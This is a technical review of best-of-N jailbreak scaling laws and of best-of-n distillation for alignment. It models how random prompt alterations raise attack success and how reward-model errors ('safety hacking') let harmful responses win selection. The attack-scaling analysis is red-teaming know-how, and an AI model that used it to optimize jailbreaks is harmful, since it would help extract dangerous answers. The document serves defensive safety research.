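A rising exponent would also explain why the earlier forecasts were too low, since a line fitted to the first attempts would be too shallow for later ones. Nine of SABER's twelve forecasts at 1,000 attempts were below the true rate. But the exponent changes little over a single tenfold increase in attempts, so SABER can still be accurate when forecasting from 100 attempts to 1,000. On the smaller Qwen model, Biroli found the two methods equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

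He attributes the crossover to researchers testing a finite number of requests. In the table of four requests above, only the one with a *p* of 0.01% has a realistic chance of remaining unbroken after many more than 10,000 attempts. From then on, the failure rate is one quarter of 0.9999^*N*, which falls exponentially. A fifth request with a smaller *p* would delay the shift to exponential decline. Any finite test set has a hardest request, so its curve must eventually become exponential unless some request has a *p* of zero.

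To test this, Biroli drew random subsets from his 400 AdvBench requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest request dominated, and this crossover came later in larger subsets. If the crossover reflected a minimum *p* that the model had for all requests, adding requests should not have moved it.

The judge affected the crossover even more. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the crossover came at about 100 attempts when Granite Guardian judged the answers. With the stricter HarmBench judge, it did not appear within 10,000 attempts and, according to the fitted model, would come at about 20,000. Biroli labeled 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, and estimated from these labels that 14% of the answers flagged by Granite were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. On the 20 hardest requests, nearly all of the flags from Granite alone were false. If a judge wrongly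 flags about 1% of the answers to a request, the request's apparent *p* is at least 1%, so its measured curve is exponential even if the model always refuses.

These results do not refute Halder and colleagues, because Biroli used only random changes and says his model does not cover attacks that search for effective text. Such text may well raise *p* for every request, as it seems to have done on Llama-3.2-3B. Repeating those experiments with more requests would help show whether the size of the test set causes the crossover. If it does, the crossover should move to larger *N*.

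### New alterations and repeated answers

An attacker with 500 attempts can alter the request 500 times, or alter it five times and sample 100 answers to each version. Studies that count only the total number of attempts do not separate the randomness in the alterations from the randomness in the answers. Biroli measured the two separately by drawing up to 300 answers to each of up to 100 altered versions of every request.

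The difference can be large. Suppose again that one altered version in 200 works 30% of the time and the others never do. Using a new version for each of 500 attempts gives a 53% chance of success. Sampling 100 answers to each of five versions gives only about 2.5%, because the attack can succeed only if one of the five is a version that works. For the same number of attempts, using a new version each time is never worse on average than sampling repeated answers, and it is better whenever *p* varies between versions.

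Biroli's model gives each altered version of a request its own *p*:

*p* = *e*^(−*r* − *h*/*T*)

In this formula, *r* is a barrier that belongs to the request and stays the same for every version. The second barrier, *h*, changes at random with each alteration, and *T* is the temperature. Higher values of *h* are exponentially rarer, at a rate that differs between requests. If *r* is 2 and *h* is 3, *p* is 0.7% at temperature 1. An alteration with *h* near zero raises *p* to 14%, the maximum for this request at that temperature.

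Five numbers then describe how a model responds to the attack: the average and spread of *r* across requests, the average and spread of the requests' susceptibility to alteration, and the correlation between *r* and susceptibility. Susceptibility measures how quickly high values of *h* become rare. Success rates calculated from these five numbers differed from the measured rates by an average of 3.6 percentage points across different combinations of alterations and answers. Fitting two numbers to each of 400 requests separately, 800 in all, reduced the average error only to 3.4 points.

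Biroli found further evidence in the internal state of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which he recorded after the model had processed an altered prompt but before it generated any text. A simple linear formula based on that state explained 69% of the variation in log *p* between versions of the same request. The same method found no such relationship at the model's input layer. This may help explain why Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in the text of successful prompts, although Biroli mostly altered prompts in a different way. He added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to its weights. A check with scrambled letters and changed capitalization gave different values for the five numbers but supported the same formula.

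### Average barriers, spread and defense

Averaging *p* over all the altered versions of a request gives it a single barrier. The average and the spread (standard deviation) of these barriers across requests largely determine how the success rate grows when each attempt uses a new alteration. Biroli estimated them for five models at temperature 1:

| Model | Average barrier | Spread | *p* at the average barrier | Noise level |
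|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base version) | 0.72 | 0.32 | 49% | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.40 | 1.76 | 1.2% | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.07 | 0.55 | 4.6% | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.75 | 1.89 | 6.4% | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3.03 | 0.69 | 4.8% | 0.080 |

The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B are the most informative pair because they differ in training but received the same amount of noise. Developers had trained the instruct version to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This training made nearly all requests harder, but some far more than others, so the instruct version has a much higher average barrier and a much wider spread. About two-thirds of requests have a *p* between 35% and 67% in the base version, and between 0.2% and 7% in the instruct version.

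Comparisons between model families are much less informative, because Biroli adjusted the noise for each family until the typical request had a success rate of 1% to 5%, which makes the models look about equally vulnerable. The levels also depend on the judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is safer than the 3B version according to Granite, the judge used for the table, but the HarmBench judge reverses the order, with average barriers of 6.07 for the 7B version and 6.53 for the 3B version. Biroli did not repeat the analysis of the base version with the stricter judge, so the size of the gap between the base and instruct versions is uncertain.

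Biroli argues that varying the barrier widely across requests protects better against an attacker who makes many attempts than giving every request the same high barrier. Suppose one model has a *p* of 1% on every request, while another has 10% on half of them and 0.1% on the rest. Their average barriers are the same. After 10 attempts, the attacker succeeds on 10% of requests to the uniform model and 33% of those to the uneven one. After 1,000 attempts, the figures are nearly 100% for the uniform model and 82% for the uneven one. The uneven model does worse at first, but some of its requests take many more attempts to jailbreak.

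This argument gives all requests equal weight. A wide spread of barriers protects people only if the most dangerous requests also have the highest barriers. A model that resisted minor requests but complied with dangerous ones could have the same attack-success curve. Raising the average barrier without narrowing the spread lowers attack success at every number of attempts.

Most of Llama's protection in these tests came from *h*, the part of the barrier that changes with each alteration. Llama's average *r* was 0.47, so a lucky alteration could give an attacker a reusable prompt with a *p* of about 62% on a typical request. Gemma's average *r* was 2.68, which limits *p* to about 7% even for the luckiest alteration. Biroli notes that the developers of Llama and Gemma used different safety training methods, but he did not test whether those methods caused the difference.

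## Training a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs

In 2024, several research groups published methods for best-of-*n* distillation, which trains a model to imitate its own best-of-*n* outputs. The methods need different data, but they all approximate the same form of reinforcement learning, which penalizes a model's worst answers much more than it rewards its best ones.

### The rank of the winner

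Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the calculations are simpler with ranks. A response's calibrated reward is the share of the base policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, with ties counting half, so a response that outscores 90% of them and ties with none has a calibrated reward of 0.9. Balashankar and colleagues prove that if no two responses tie, the base policy's calibrated rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any prompt and reward model.

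The winner of *n* draws has a calibrated reward of at most *u* only if all *n* responses do. Each one does with probability *u*, so the chance for the winner is

*u*^*n*

With *n* = 4, the winner comes from the bottom half of the base policy's responses 6.25% of the time and from the top tenth 34% of the time. Selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank *u* by *n* × *u*^(*n*−1), the derivative of *u*^*n*. For *n* = 4, the best response becomes four times as likely and the median response half as likely. A response at rank 0.1 becomes 250 times less likely.

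The win rate of best-of-*n* is the chance that the response it selects scores higher than a fresh response from the base policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain it using *n* + 1 draws from the base policy, with *n* used for best-of-*n* and one for comparison. Each draw is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-*n* wins with probability *n*/(*n* + 1).

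The KL divergence from the base policy is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the factor above. That logarithm is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*. The average of log *u* for a winner is −1/*n*, which gives

KL divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

| *n* | Win rate over the base policy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 |

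Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, calculated that best-of-*n* comes within one percentage point of the highest win rate any policy can reach at the same KL divergence. The gap is largest at *n* = 2.

Both formulas assume that ties never happen. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. They give the example of a model with two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. At most, selection removes the bad response and doubles the probability of the good one, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at *n* = 16, and its value keeps growing with *n*.

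The error is small when the model rarely repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. If that probability is one in a million, the error at *n* = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. The error can be large for a prompt with one dominant answer, such as a question about France's capital. It may also be large for a model that refuses in nearly the same words every time. In the earlier example, where a single refusal had a probability of 95%, the KL divergence could not exceed 0.051 nats for any *n*.

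### Paying for the samples once

With distillation, the developer generates the extra samples once, during training, instead of every time someone uses the model. The finished policy also needs no reward model.

Best-of-n selection is more flexible than training a model to imitate the selected outputs. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that a developer who improves the reward model can use it for selection immediately, whereas a trained policy needs retraining.

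### The logarithm of the rank as a reward

The ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is exactly the best-of-*n* distribution when the reward is log *u*, the logarithm of the calibrated reward, and the penalty weight β is 1/(*n* − 1). The solution's multiplier for each response, *e*^(reward ÷ β), is then *e*^((*n*−1) log *u*) = *u*^(*n*−1), and rescaling supplies the missing factor of *n*. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives this equivalence and adds a small correction for ties.

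The number of candidates therefore sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-4 corresponds to a β of 1/3 and best-of-16 to a β of 1/15, so a larger *n* lets the policy move further from the base policy.

The logarithm makes the reward rise much faster at low ranks than at high ones. Improving a response from rank 0.01 to the median raises the reward by 3.9, from −4.6 to −0.69, while improving it from the median to the top adds only 0.69, bringing the reward to 0. Sessa and colleagues conclude that training on this reward mainly teaches a model to avoid bad answers. They also conjecture that it is harder to exploit than an ordinary reward, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

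The ideal solution generally differs from best-of-*n* when the reward model's raw scores replace log *u*. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the two converge when responses are long and *n* grows exponentially with their length.

### Fine-tuning on winners and losers

The simplest way to distil best-of-*n* sampling into a model is to draw *n* responses to each training prompt, keep the best one, and train the model to make it more probable. Meta used best-of-*n* outputs this way when it fine-tuned Llama 2. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, this training would reproduce the best-of-*n* distribution, but in practice Gui and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over the base policy.

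Training only on the best of *n* responses discards the other *n* − 1, so the model gets no examples of what to avoid. It also minimizes the forward KL divergence, which penalizes rare bad answers only lightly because it averages over the responses that best-of-*n* selection would give. Suppose selection returns a bad answer once in a million draws, and the trained policy matches it except that it gives bad answers 1% of the time. The forward KL divergence is only 0.01 nats. The reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained policy's own responses, is about 0.08 nats, because it penalizes each bad answer by how unlikely that answer is under selection.

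BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, makes use of the losers by training on the best and worst of the *n* responses to each prompt. Under the best-of-*n* distribution, the log-probability of the best response rises relative to that of the worst by an average of

(*n* − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1))

This is the average difference between their log-rank rewards, divided by β. For *n* = 4 it is 5.5, so the odds of the best response against the worst should rise by a factor of about 245. The training loss is the squared difference between this target and the change the model has actually made. Because the true difference varies from pair to pair, training every pair toward the same average can only approximate the best-of-*n* distribution.

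A model can also reach the target by making both the best and worst responses less likely, as long as the worst falls further. Gui and colleagues saw this happen, and the lost probability moved to very long responses. They therefore add the loss for fine-tuning on the best responses, which keeps those responses probable, and weight the two losses so that they contribute about equally.

The experiments with BoNBoN used Pythia-2.8B, a small open-weight model, and up to eight responses per prompt. BoNBoN achieved higher win rates for a given KL divergence than direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Versions of DPO with similar win rates wrote answers up to nearly twice as long.

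### Variational best-of-n

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimize the reverse KL divergence directly. The model being trained writes a response, the training program estimates that response's rank among the base policy's responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model. The researchers show that their objective is never lower than

(*n* − 1) × average of log *u* − KL divergence from the base policy

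Dividing this expression by *n* − 1 gives the log-rank reward with a penalty weight of 1/(*n* − 1). Models trained on the simpler expression did about as well as those trained on the full objective.

The method needs enough base responses to each prompt to estimate ranks, but their number does not depend on *n*. A developer can draw them once, before training, and then raise *n* by changing its value in the formula. Amini and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between ranks estimated from 250 responses and ranks estimated from 600 for any of 5,000 prompts. When *n* was 10, 32 responses per prompt were enough to give competitive results.

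They trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews and Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts. On the reviews, their method produced half of the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence among the fine-tuned models they compared. Best-of-*n* selection itself still did better than any of the fine-tuned models.

### BOND and repeated rounds

BOND, from Google DeepMind, minimizes a weighted average of the forward and reverse KL divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence. Sessa and colleagues say that minimizing the forward divergence alone can leave a policy spread over too many responses, while minimizing the reverse alone can make it collapse onto too few. In a summarization test with *n* = 8, weighting the two equally lowered both divergences and raised ranks about as much as minimizing the reverse divergence alone.

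A large *n* causes problems for any one-step method. Drawing winners takes a lot of compute, and because the target contains *u*^(*n*−1), small errors in the estimated ranks become large errors in the target. At *n* = 16, estimating a rank as 0.90 when it is 0.95 more than halves the response's target probability. A large *n* also favors responses that exploit mistakes in the reward model, as discussed in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025).

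BOND avoids the first two problems by repeating a small selection step. If the model learns its best-of-2 distribution and the updated model then does the same, the winner's distribution goes from *u*² to (*u*²)², or *u*⁴. After *M* rounds of best-of-*n*, the effective number of candidates is *n*^*M*. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would equal best-of-1,024, although the program never compares more than two candidates at a time.

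J-BOND, the practical version, works gradually instead of in separate rounds. It keeps a second copy of the model, called the anchor, and moves the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way toward the trained model's weights at every step. For each prompt, the anchor generates two responses and the trained model generates one. J-BOND fine-tunes the trained model on the better of the two anchor responses. It also gives the trained model's response a reward of −log 16, or about −2.8, if that response scores worse than both anchor responses, and zero otherwise.

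Sessa and colleagues chose log 16 to match the ideal reward at the median. A median response loses to both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, which equals the ideal reward of log 0.5. But a response in the bottom 0.01% should get a reward of −9.2 or lower, and J-BOND never gives less than −2.8. As a result, it hardly distinguishes a very bad response from an ordinary bad one, at least in any single step.

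In tests on Google's open-weight Gemma models, J-BOND reached higher rewards at a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm run with four different penalty strengths. The researchers also didn't have to choose *n* in advance, since the reward kept rising as training went on. However, in *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive in practice" and propose a faster alternative.

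### Where the copy differs from the original

All these methods estimate ranks or learn from winners using a limited number of samples, which is least reliable for the worst responses. Balashankar and colleagues estimate ranks from 100 base responses per prompt. Their error bound implies that, for a given prompt, every estimated rank is within about 0.14 of the true one with 95% probability. That is enough to tell good answers from mediocre ones, but a response at rank 0.01 has a 37% chance of scoring below all 100 samples, in which case it can't be distinguished from a response at rank 0.0001. If the base policy gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 attempts, 100 samples have a 99% chance of containing no harmful answer.

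The model may also be unable to represent the best-of-*n* distribution. Selection compares complete responses, while a trained model must generate each token before the rest of the response exists. It must also use one set of weights for every prompt. The proofs that training recovers the best-of-*n* distribution assume that some setting of the weights produces it. The gap that Amini and colleagues measured between their trained models and actual selection may come from this limit, imperfect optimization, or both.

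A higher sampling temperature can widen the gap. On Amini and colleagues' summarization task, BoNBoN was competitive at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but much worse at 0.75 and 1. Variational best-of-*n* did better at the higher temperatures but no longer beat ordinary reinforcement learning there. Hughes and colleagues ran their main jailbreaking experiments at temperature 1, so results at low temperatures may make a distilled model look safer than it would be under attack.

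Best-of-n selection works on any prompt whose answers the reward model can score, whereas a distilled policy has to generalize from its training prompts. Amini and colleagues tested this by training a model only on Reddit posts about relationships and then having it summarize posts on other subjects. Performance was mostly about the same. This is encouraging but provides little evidence about jailbreaks, because a post on another subject is still ordinary English, unlike a harmful request with scrambled letters.

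### Training for harmlessness

Most of these experiments did not involve refusals. Amini and colleagues trained only on movie reviews and summaries. Sessa and colleagues used summaries and general conversation. They also report that Gemma 1.1 7B, which Google trained with J-BOND, did better on safety than another company's model, Mistral 7B v0.2. The two models differ in many ways besides distillation, so the comparison can't show what J-BOND contributed.

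Gui and colleagues trained on a public Anthropic dataset that mixes conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and they reported only a single win rate for the whole mixture. They used the same reward model to rank the training responses and judge the results, so the test could not show whether the trained policy had learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

Balashankar and colleagues ran the most direct test, with BoNBoN and BOND as baselines, on Anthropic's harmlessness data alone. They trained PaLM-2 S, a Google model, and scored it with a reward model built on the larger PaLM-2 M. The reward model's scores matched human preferences on 77.0% of the harmlessness comparisons, and the researchers note that human raters often agree with one another less than that. Both baselines had lower win rates at a given KL divergence than the researchers' own method, which in this test used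 the calibrated reward instead of its logarithm. The researchers also scored the methods on the worst of several responses, and they designed another version of their reward for that outcome.

An ordinary win rate is a poor measure of rare harmful answers. If training removed the worst 1% of a model's responses and changed nothing else, the average rank would rise from 0.5 to 0.505. The win rate over the base policy would then be 50.5%, barely distinguishable from no improvement. A model could also reach a win rate of 80% by writing more polite refusals while complying with harmful requests as often as before.

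## What best-of-n training does to an attacker's odds

For an attacker who can keep trying, all that matters is the chance that a single attempt gets a harmful answer. Win rates don't measure that chance, but a short calculation shows how best-of-*n* distillation should change it. The result is derived mathematically rather than measured on a trained model, and it may not hold if its assumptions are wrong.

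### The harmful share after training

Let *q* be the chance that the base policy answers a given request harmfully. The calculation assumes that the reward model scores every harmful response below every safe one and that distillation reproduces the best-of-*n* distribution exactly.

With perfect ranking, any safe candidate outscores every harmful one, so selection returns a harmful response only if all *n* candidates are harmful. Each candidate is independently harmful with probability *q*, so this happens with probability *q*^*n*. In Beirami and colleagues' example with two equally likely responses, selection returns the bad one with probability 1/2^*n*.

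With exact distillation, *q*^*n* is also the trained policy's *p*. An attacker who makes *N* attempts at the request therefore succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *q*^*n*)^*N*

The expected number of attempts needed for one success is 1/*p*, so training raises it from 1/*q* to 1/*q*^*n*. For *n* = 4:

| *q* | *p* after training | Expected attempts before | Expected attempts after |
|---|---|---|---|
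| 1% | 0.000001% | 100 | 100 million |
| 10% | 0.01% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 6.25% | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 66% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Each extra candidate multiplies the expected number of attempts by 1/*q*, which is a factor of 10 when *q* is 10% but only 1.1 when *q* is 90%. Training therefore helps most on requests the base policy almost always refuses, and hardly at all on requests it usually answers.

The same formula gives the *n* a trainer needs. Limiting an attacker with a million attempts to a 1% chance of success requires a *q*^*n* of about one in 100 million, which means an *n* of 8 if *q* is 10%, 27 if *q* is 50% and 175 if *q* is 90%. The required *n* grows only with the logarithm of *N*, so under these assumptions a trainer could keep even a very persistent attacker's chance of success low on all but the easiest requests.

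### A mixture of easy and hard requests

Suppose that *q* varies between requests according to the Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues used in their simulations, with α = 0.4 and β = 4. The base policy's ASR@1 is the average *q*, or 9.1%. After training with *n* = 4, ASR@1 is the average of *q*⁴:

(0.4/4.4) × (1.4/5.4) × (2.4/6.4) × (3.4/7.4) ≈ 0.4%

Averaging the formula for *N* attempts over the same distribution gives:

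| Attempts per request | ASR, base policy | ASR, trained policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.4% | 22-fold |
| 100 | 74% | 10% | 7.5-fold |
| 1,000 | 89% | 21% | 4.3-fold |
| 10,000 | 96% | 33% | 2.9-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 56% | 1.8-fold |

Training makes attacks 22 times less successful when the attacker has one attempt per request, but only 4.3 times less successful when the attacker has 1,000. A single-attempt test therefore overstates the protection against a persistent attacker, who eventually finds many of the harmful answers that training makes rarer but doesn't eliminate.

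The protection is still substantial. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts per request against the trained policy succeeds on about as many requests as one who makes three against the base policy. After a million attempts, the attacker has still failed on 44% of requests, compared with less than 1% before training.

Training also makes the success rate rise more slowly at large *N*. In the Beta distribution, the share of requests with *q* below a small value *x* is proportional to *x*^α. After training, *p* = *q*^*n*, so *p* is below *x* exactly when *q* is below *x*^(1/*n*), and the share of such requests is proportional to *x*^(α/*n*). The exponent that determines how fast the failure rate falls with *N* therefore drops from α to α/*n*, here from 0.4 to 0.1. Halving the failure rate at large *N* then takes 5.7 times as many attempts against the base policy and 1,024 times as many against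 the trained one.

This result doesn't depend on the Beta distribution. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the failure rate falls as *N*^(−*b*) at large *N* if the density of *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. So if the distribution of *q* has exponent α near zero, ideal training changes the exponent to α/*n*. The paper also uses the jailbreaking data of Hughes and colleagues to confirm that the failure rate for each individual request falls exponentially.

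The figures in the table depend more heavily on the choice of distribution, because most early successes come from requests with a high *q*. Schaeffer and colleagues found that they could fit the measured distributions well only by capping the success probability, often as low as 1% or 10%. If no request had a *q* above 10%, training with *n* = 4 would leave every *p* at or below 0.01%. An attacker would then succeed on at most 9.5% of requests within 1,000 attempts, instead of 21%.

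If Biroli is right that requests' barriers follow a normal distribution, there is no fixed exponent to divide by *n*. Because barriers are logarithms, raising *q* to the power *n* multiplies them by *n*. For requests with a single wording, the average barrier and the spread both become *n* times as large. The higher average makes attacks succeed less often, and the wider spread makes success grow more slowly as *N* increases.

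### Weak wordings

Training changes each wording's chance of success from *q* to *q*^*n*. If an attacker draws a new wording for every attempt, the chance that any given attempt succeeds is the average of *q*^*n* over the wordings. This is larger than the average *q* raised to the power *n*, often by a huge factor.

Suppose that *q* is 1% for 99% of a request's wordings and 50% for the remaining 1%. The average *q* is 1.49%, so the attacker expects to need about 67 attempts. Training with *n* = 4 raises each wording's *q* to the fourth power, so the wordings that succeeded 50% of the time still succeed 6.25% of the time. The attacker draws one of these wordings about once in every 100 attempts, so the expected number of attempts rises to about 1,600. Raising the average *q* to the fourth power instead would overestimate this number at 20 million.

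Weak wordings account for about a third of the attacker's successes before training and practically all of them afterward. Finding one also helps the attacker more after training. Reusing a weak wording instead of trying random ones cuts the average number of attempts from 67 to 2 before training, and from about 1,600 to 16 afterward.

The trap model in *Escaping Alignment* makes it possible to estimate how much this matters for particular models. In that model, *p* at temperature 1 is *e*^(−*r* − *h*), and only *h* changes with the wording. Training would multiply both by *n*, but a wording with *h* near zero gains nothing from having its *h* multiplied. Averaging over all wordings gives the trained policy a barrier of

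*nr* + ln(1 + *n*/*s*)

where *s* is the request's susceptibility to alteration. The part that comes from *r* grows in proportion to *n*, while the part that comes from *h* grows only logarithmically.

With Biroli's typical fitted values for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a request takes about 13 attempts before training and would take about 195 after ideal training with *n* = 4. For Gemma-2-9B-it, the number would rise from about 20 to about 118,000. Llama gains less because most of its resistance comes from *h*, while most of Gemma's comes from *r*. These numbers are only illustrative, since the fitted values depend on the judge and the noise level.

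Hughes and colleagues measured an average success rate of 30% for saved text prompts, but how much training would weaken these prompts depends on how the success rate varies among them. If every prompt had a *q* of 30%, training with *n* = 4 would reduce it to 0.8%. If 30% of the prompts always worked and the rest never did, training would change nothing, because all *n* candidates would be harmful for the prompts that worked. At temperature 0, the researchers found something close to this second pattern, with each prompt tending to succeed or fail consistently.

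The calculation also assumes that training affects every wording, including those absent from the training data. If training misses even a small share of wordings, that share could determine the attacker's odds. Suppose *q* is 10% for all wordings of a request and training with *n* = 4 has no effect on 1% of them. The expected number of attempts would then be about 910 instead of 10,000.

### Harmful answers with high scores

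Real reward models sometimes give harmful responses high scores, and best-of-*n* selection looks for high scores. Suppose that harmful responses making up a share *m* of the base policy's output score above every safe response. Selection returns one of them whenever at least one appears among the candidates, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

When *m* is 0.1% and *n* is 16, this is 1.6%. Selection has made the misjudged responses almost 16 times as common.

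The reward model still ranks the other harmful responses correctly, and they win only if all *n* candidates come from that group. The total chance of a harmful response is therefore (*q* − *m*)^*n* + 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. For a request with *q* = 10%:

| *n* | *p* with perfect ranking | *p* with *m* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.41% |
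| 16 | practically 0 | 1.6% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 9.5% |

In this example, the reward model misjudges only one harmful response in 100, but that reduces the expected number of attempts at *n* = 4 from 10,000 to about 245. Using more than three candidates makes the policy less safe, and at about 105 candidates the gains from training disappear.

The worst case is a harmful response that scores above every safe one. A harmful response that the reward model ranks in the middle becomes rarer. Selection makes a response more common only if it scores higher than about 63% of responses for *n* = 4, or 83% for *n* = 16. The outcome so depends on how many harmful responses reach the top of the ranking, which a reward model's average accuracy doesn't show.

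Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied this problem in a two-stage system. A safety filter discards the responses it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model then picks the highest-scoring one from the rest. They call it safety hacking when the chosen response has passed the filter but is actually unsafe.

Safety hacking provably becomes almost certain as *n* grows if the unsafe responses that pass the filter have a heavier upper tail of scores than the safe ones, even if those unsafe responses are very rare and score lower on average. In one simulation, 39% of responses were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe responses that passed scored lower on average, but their scores varied much more. Their share of the selected responses rose from 2.3% with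 one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192.

The researchers also tested real models. They drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used the HarmBench classifier to identify unsafe responses among those a reward model selected. With Beaver as the reward model, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With Skywork instead, and the same responses and filter, the share fell to 6.8%.

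Wachi and colleagues divided these failures into two kinds. With 256 candidates, in 1.6% of cases only unsafe responses passed the filter, so even a perfect ranking would have returned one. These cases correspond to the *q*^*n* term in the derivation. In another 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, safe responses also passed, but an unsafe one outscored them all. Most failures therefore came from ranking errors, even with Skywork, the better reward model.

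The reward models in this experiment scored responses for quality, and the filter did most of the safety screening, so a reward model trained for harmlessness might do better. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes. The experiment tested selection without any training, but a policy that imitated the selected responses exactly would give unsafe answers at the same rates.

Wachi and colleagues propose a selection method that limits how far the distribution of chosen responses can depart from that of the responses that pass the filter. This puts a bound on safety hacking that doesn't grow with *n*. With Skywork and 256 candidates, however, the method chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection.

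### When best-of-n is nearly optimal

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-*n*. Earlier theoretical work had found it inferior to more complicated methods for maximizing the average true reward. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often a better aim, because people usually judge responses in pairs. They also measure a reward model's error in pairs, by how often it ranks two base-policy responses differently from the true reward.

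They prove that with a well-chosen *n*, best-of-*n* comes within a logarithmic factor of the best win-rate guarantee possible for any method that samples from the base policy and scores the results. Their bound on the shortfall has two parts. One grows roughly in proportion to *n* times the reward model's error, since selection can make a response at most *n* times as likely. The other shrinks as *n* grows, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain an excellent response. The best *n* balances the two, much as *n* = 3 does in the table above.

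This result is compatible with severe safety hacking, because a model can have a good win rate and still have a dangerous *p*. With *m* = 0.1% and *n* = 16, the misjudged responses lower the win rate by at most 1.6 percentage points, which might be acceptable for an ordinary chatbot. But an attacker with a 1.6% chance per attempt is practically certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts.

Sriraman and Block also propose a simple way to stop reward-model errors from growing with the number of candidates. The system draws many responses and returns a random one from the top-scoring fraction, instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. If that fraction is a quarter, no response becomes much more than four times as likely as it would be without selection, however many candidates the system draws.

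For the request with *q* = 10% and *m* = 0.1%, the ideal version of this method would return only responses from the top quarter of the base policy's distribution. That quarter contains the misjudged harmful responses but no other harmful ones, so *p* would be 0.4%. Ordinary best-of-*n* does equally well at *n* = 3 or 4 but gets worse as *n* increases. The top-quarter method makes it safer to sample many candidates, but it can't remove the harmful responses that the reward model scores highly.

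### Limits of imperfect distillation

Even with perfect ranking, a trained policy is unlikely to match *q*^*n* when that number is tiny. For *q* = 1% and *n* = 4, the target is one harmful answer in 100 million, so one million selected responses to that request would have only about a 1% chance of including a harmful one. A policy that gave a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts would fit those data almost as well as one that matched the target, but each attempt by an attacker would be 1,000 times as likely to succeed.

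Small errors of this kind can greatly increase an attacker's success rate over many attempts. If imperfect training adds 0.01 percentage points to every request's *p* in the Beta example, ASR@1,000 rises only from 21% to about 28%, but ASR@10,000 rises from 33% to about 75%. After a million attempts, the attacker succeeds on practically all requests instead of 56% of them.

Halder and colleagues predict exponential growth in this situation because *p* has a minimum across requests. Reward-model errors could also create such a minimum if, for every request, the base policy sometimes gives a harmful answer that the reward model misjudges. The exponent α/*n* would then describe the curve only until the number of attempts approached one divided by that minimum.

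If the base policy has a minimum *q*, ideal training lowers that minimum but doesn't remove it. Halder and colleagues found a minimum of about 10% for Llama-3.2-3B under optimized attack text. At that minimum, ideal training with *n* = 4 would raise the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a 0.5% failure rate from 50 to about 53,000. The attacker's failure rate would still fall exponentially with the number of attempts.

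A developer can check how closely a trained policy follows the formula on requests with an intermediate *q*. If the base policy answers a request harmfully half the time, a policy trained with *n* = 4 should do so 6.25% of the time, which a few hundred samples can test. A much higher rate would indicate ranking errors or imperfect distillation. A good match would be less informative about requests with a *q* of 1%, because their predicted rate is far too low to measure by ordinary sampling.

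### The gain from repetition

Ideal training lowers ASR@*N* at a fixed number of attempts for every request that the base policy sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. In the Beta example, ASR@1,000 falls from 89% to 21%. With an imperfect reward model, the improvement depends on *n*, and too large an *n* can make the policy less safe than before training.

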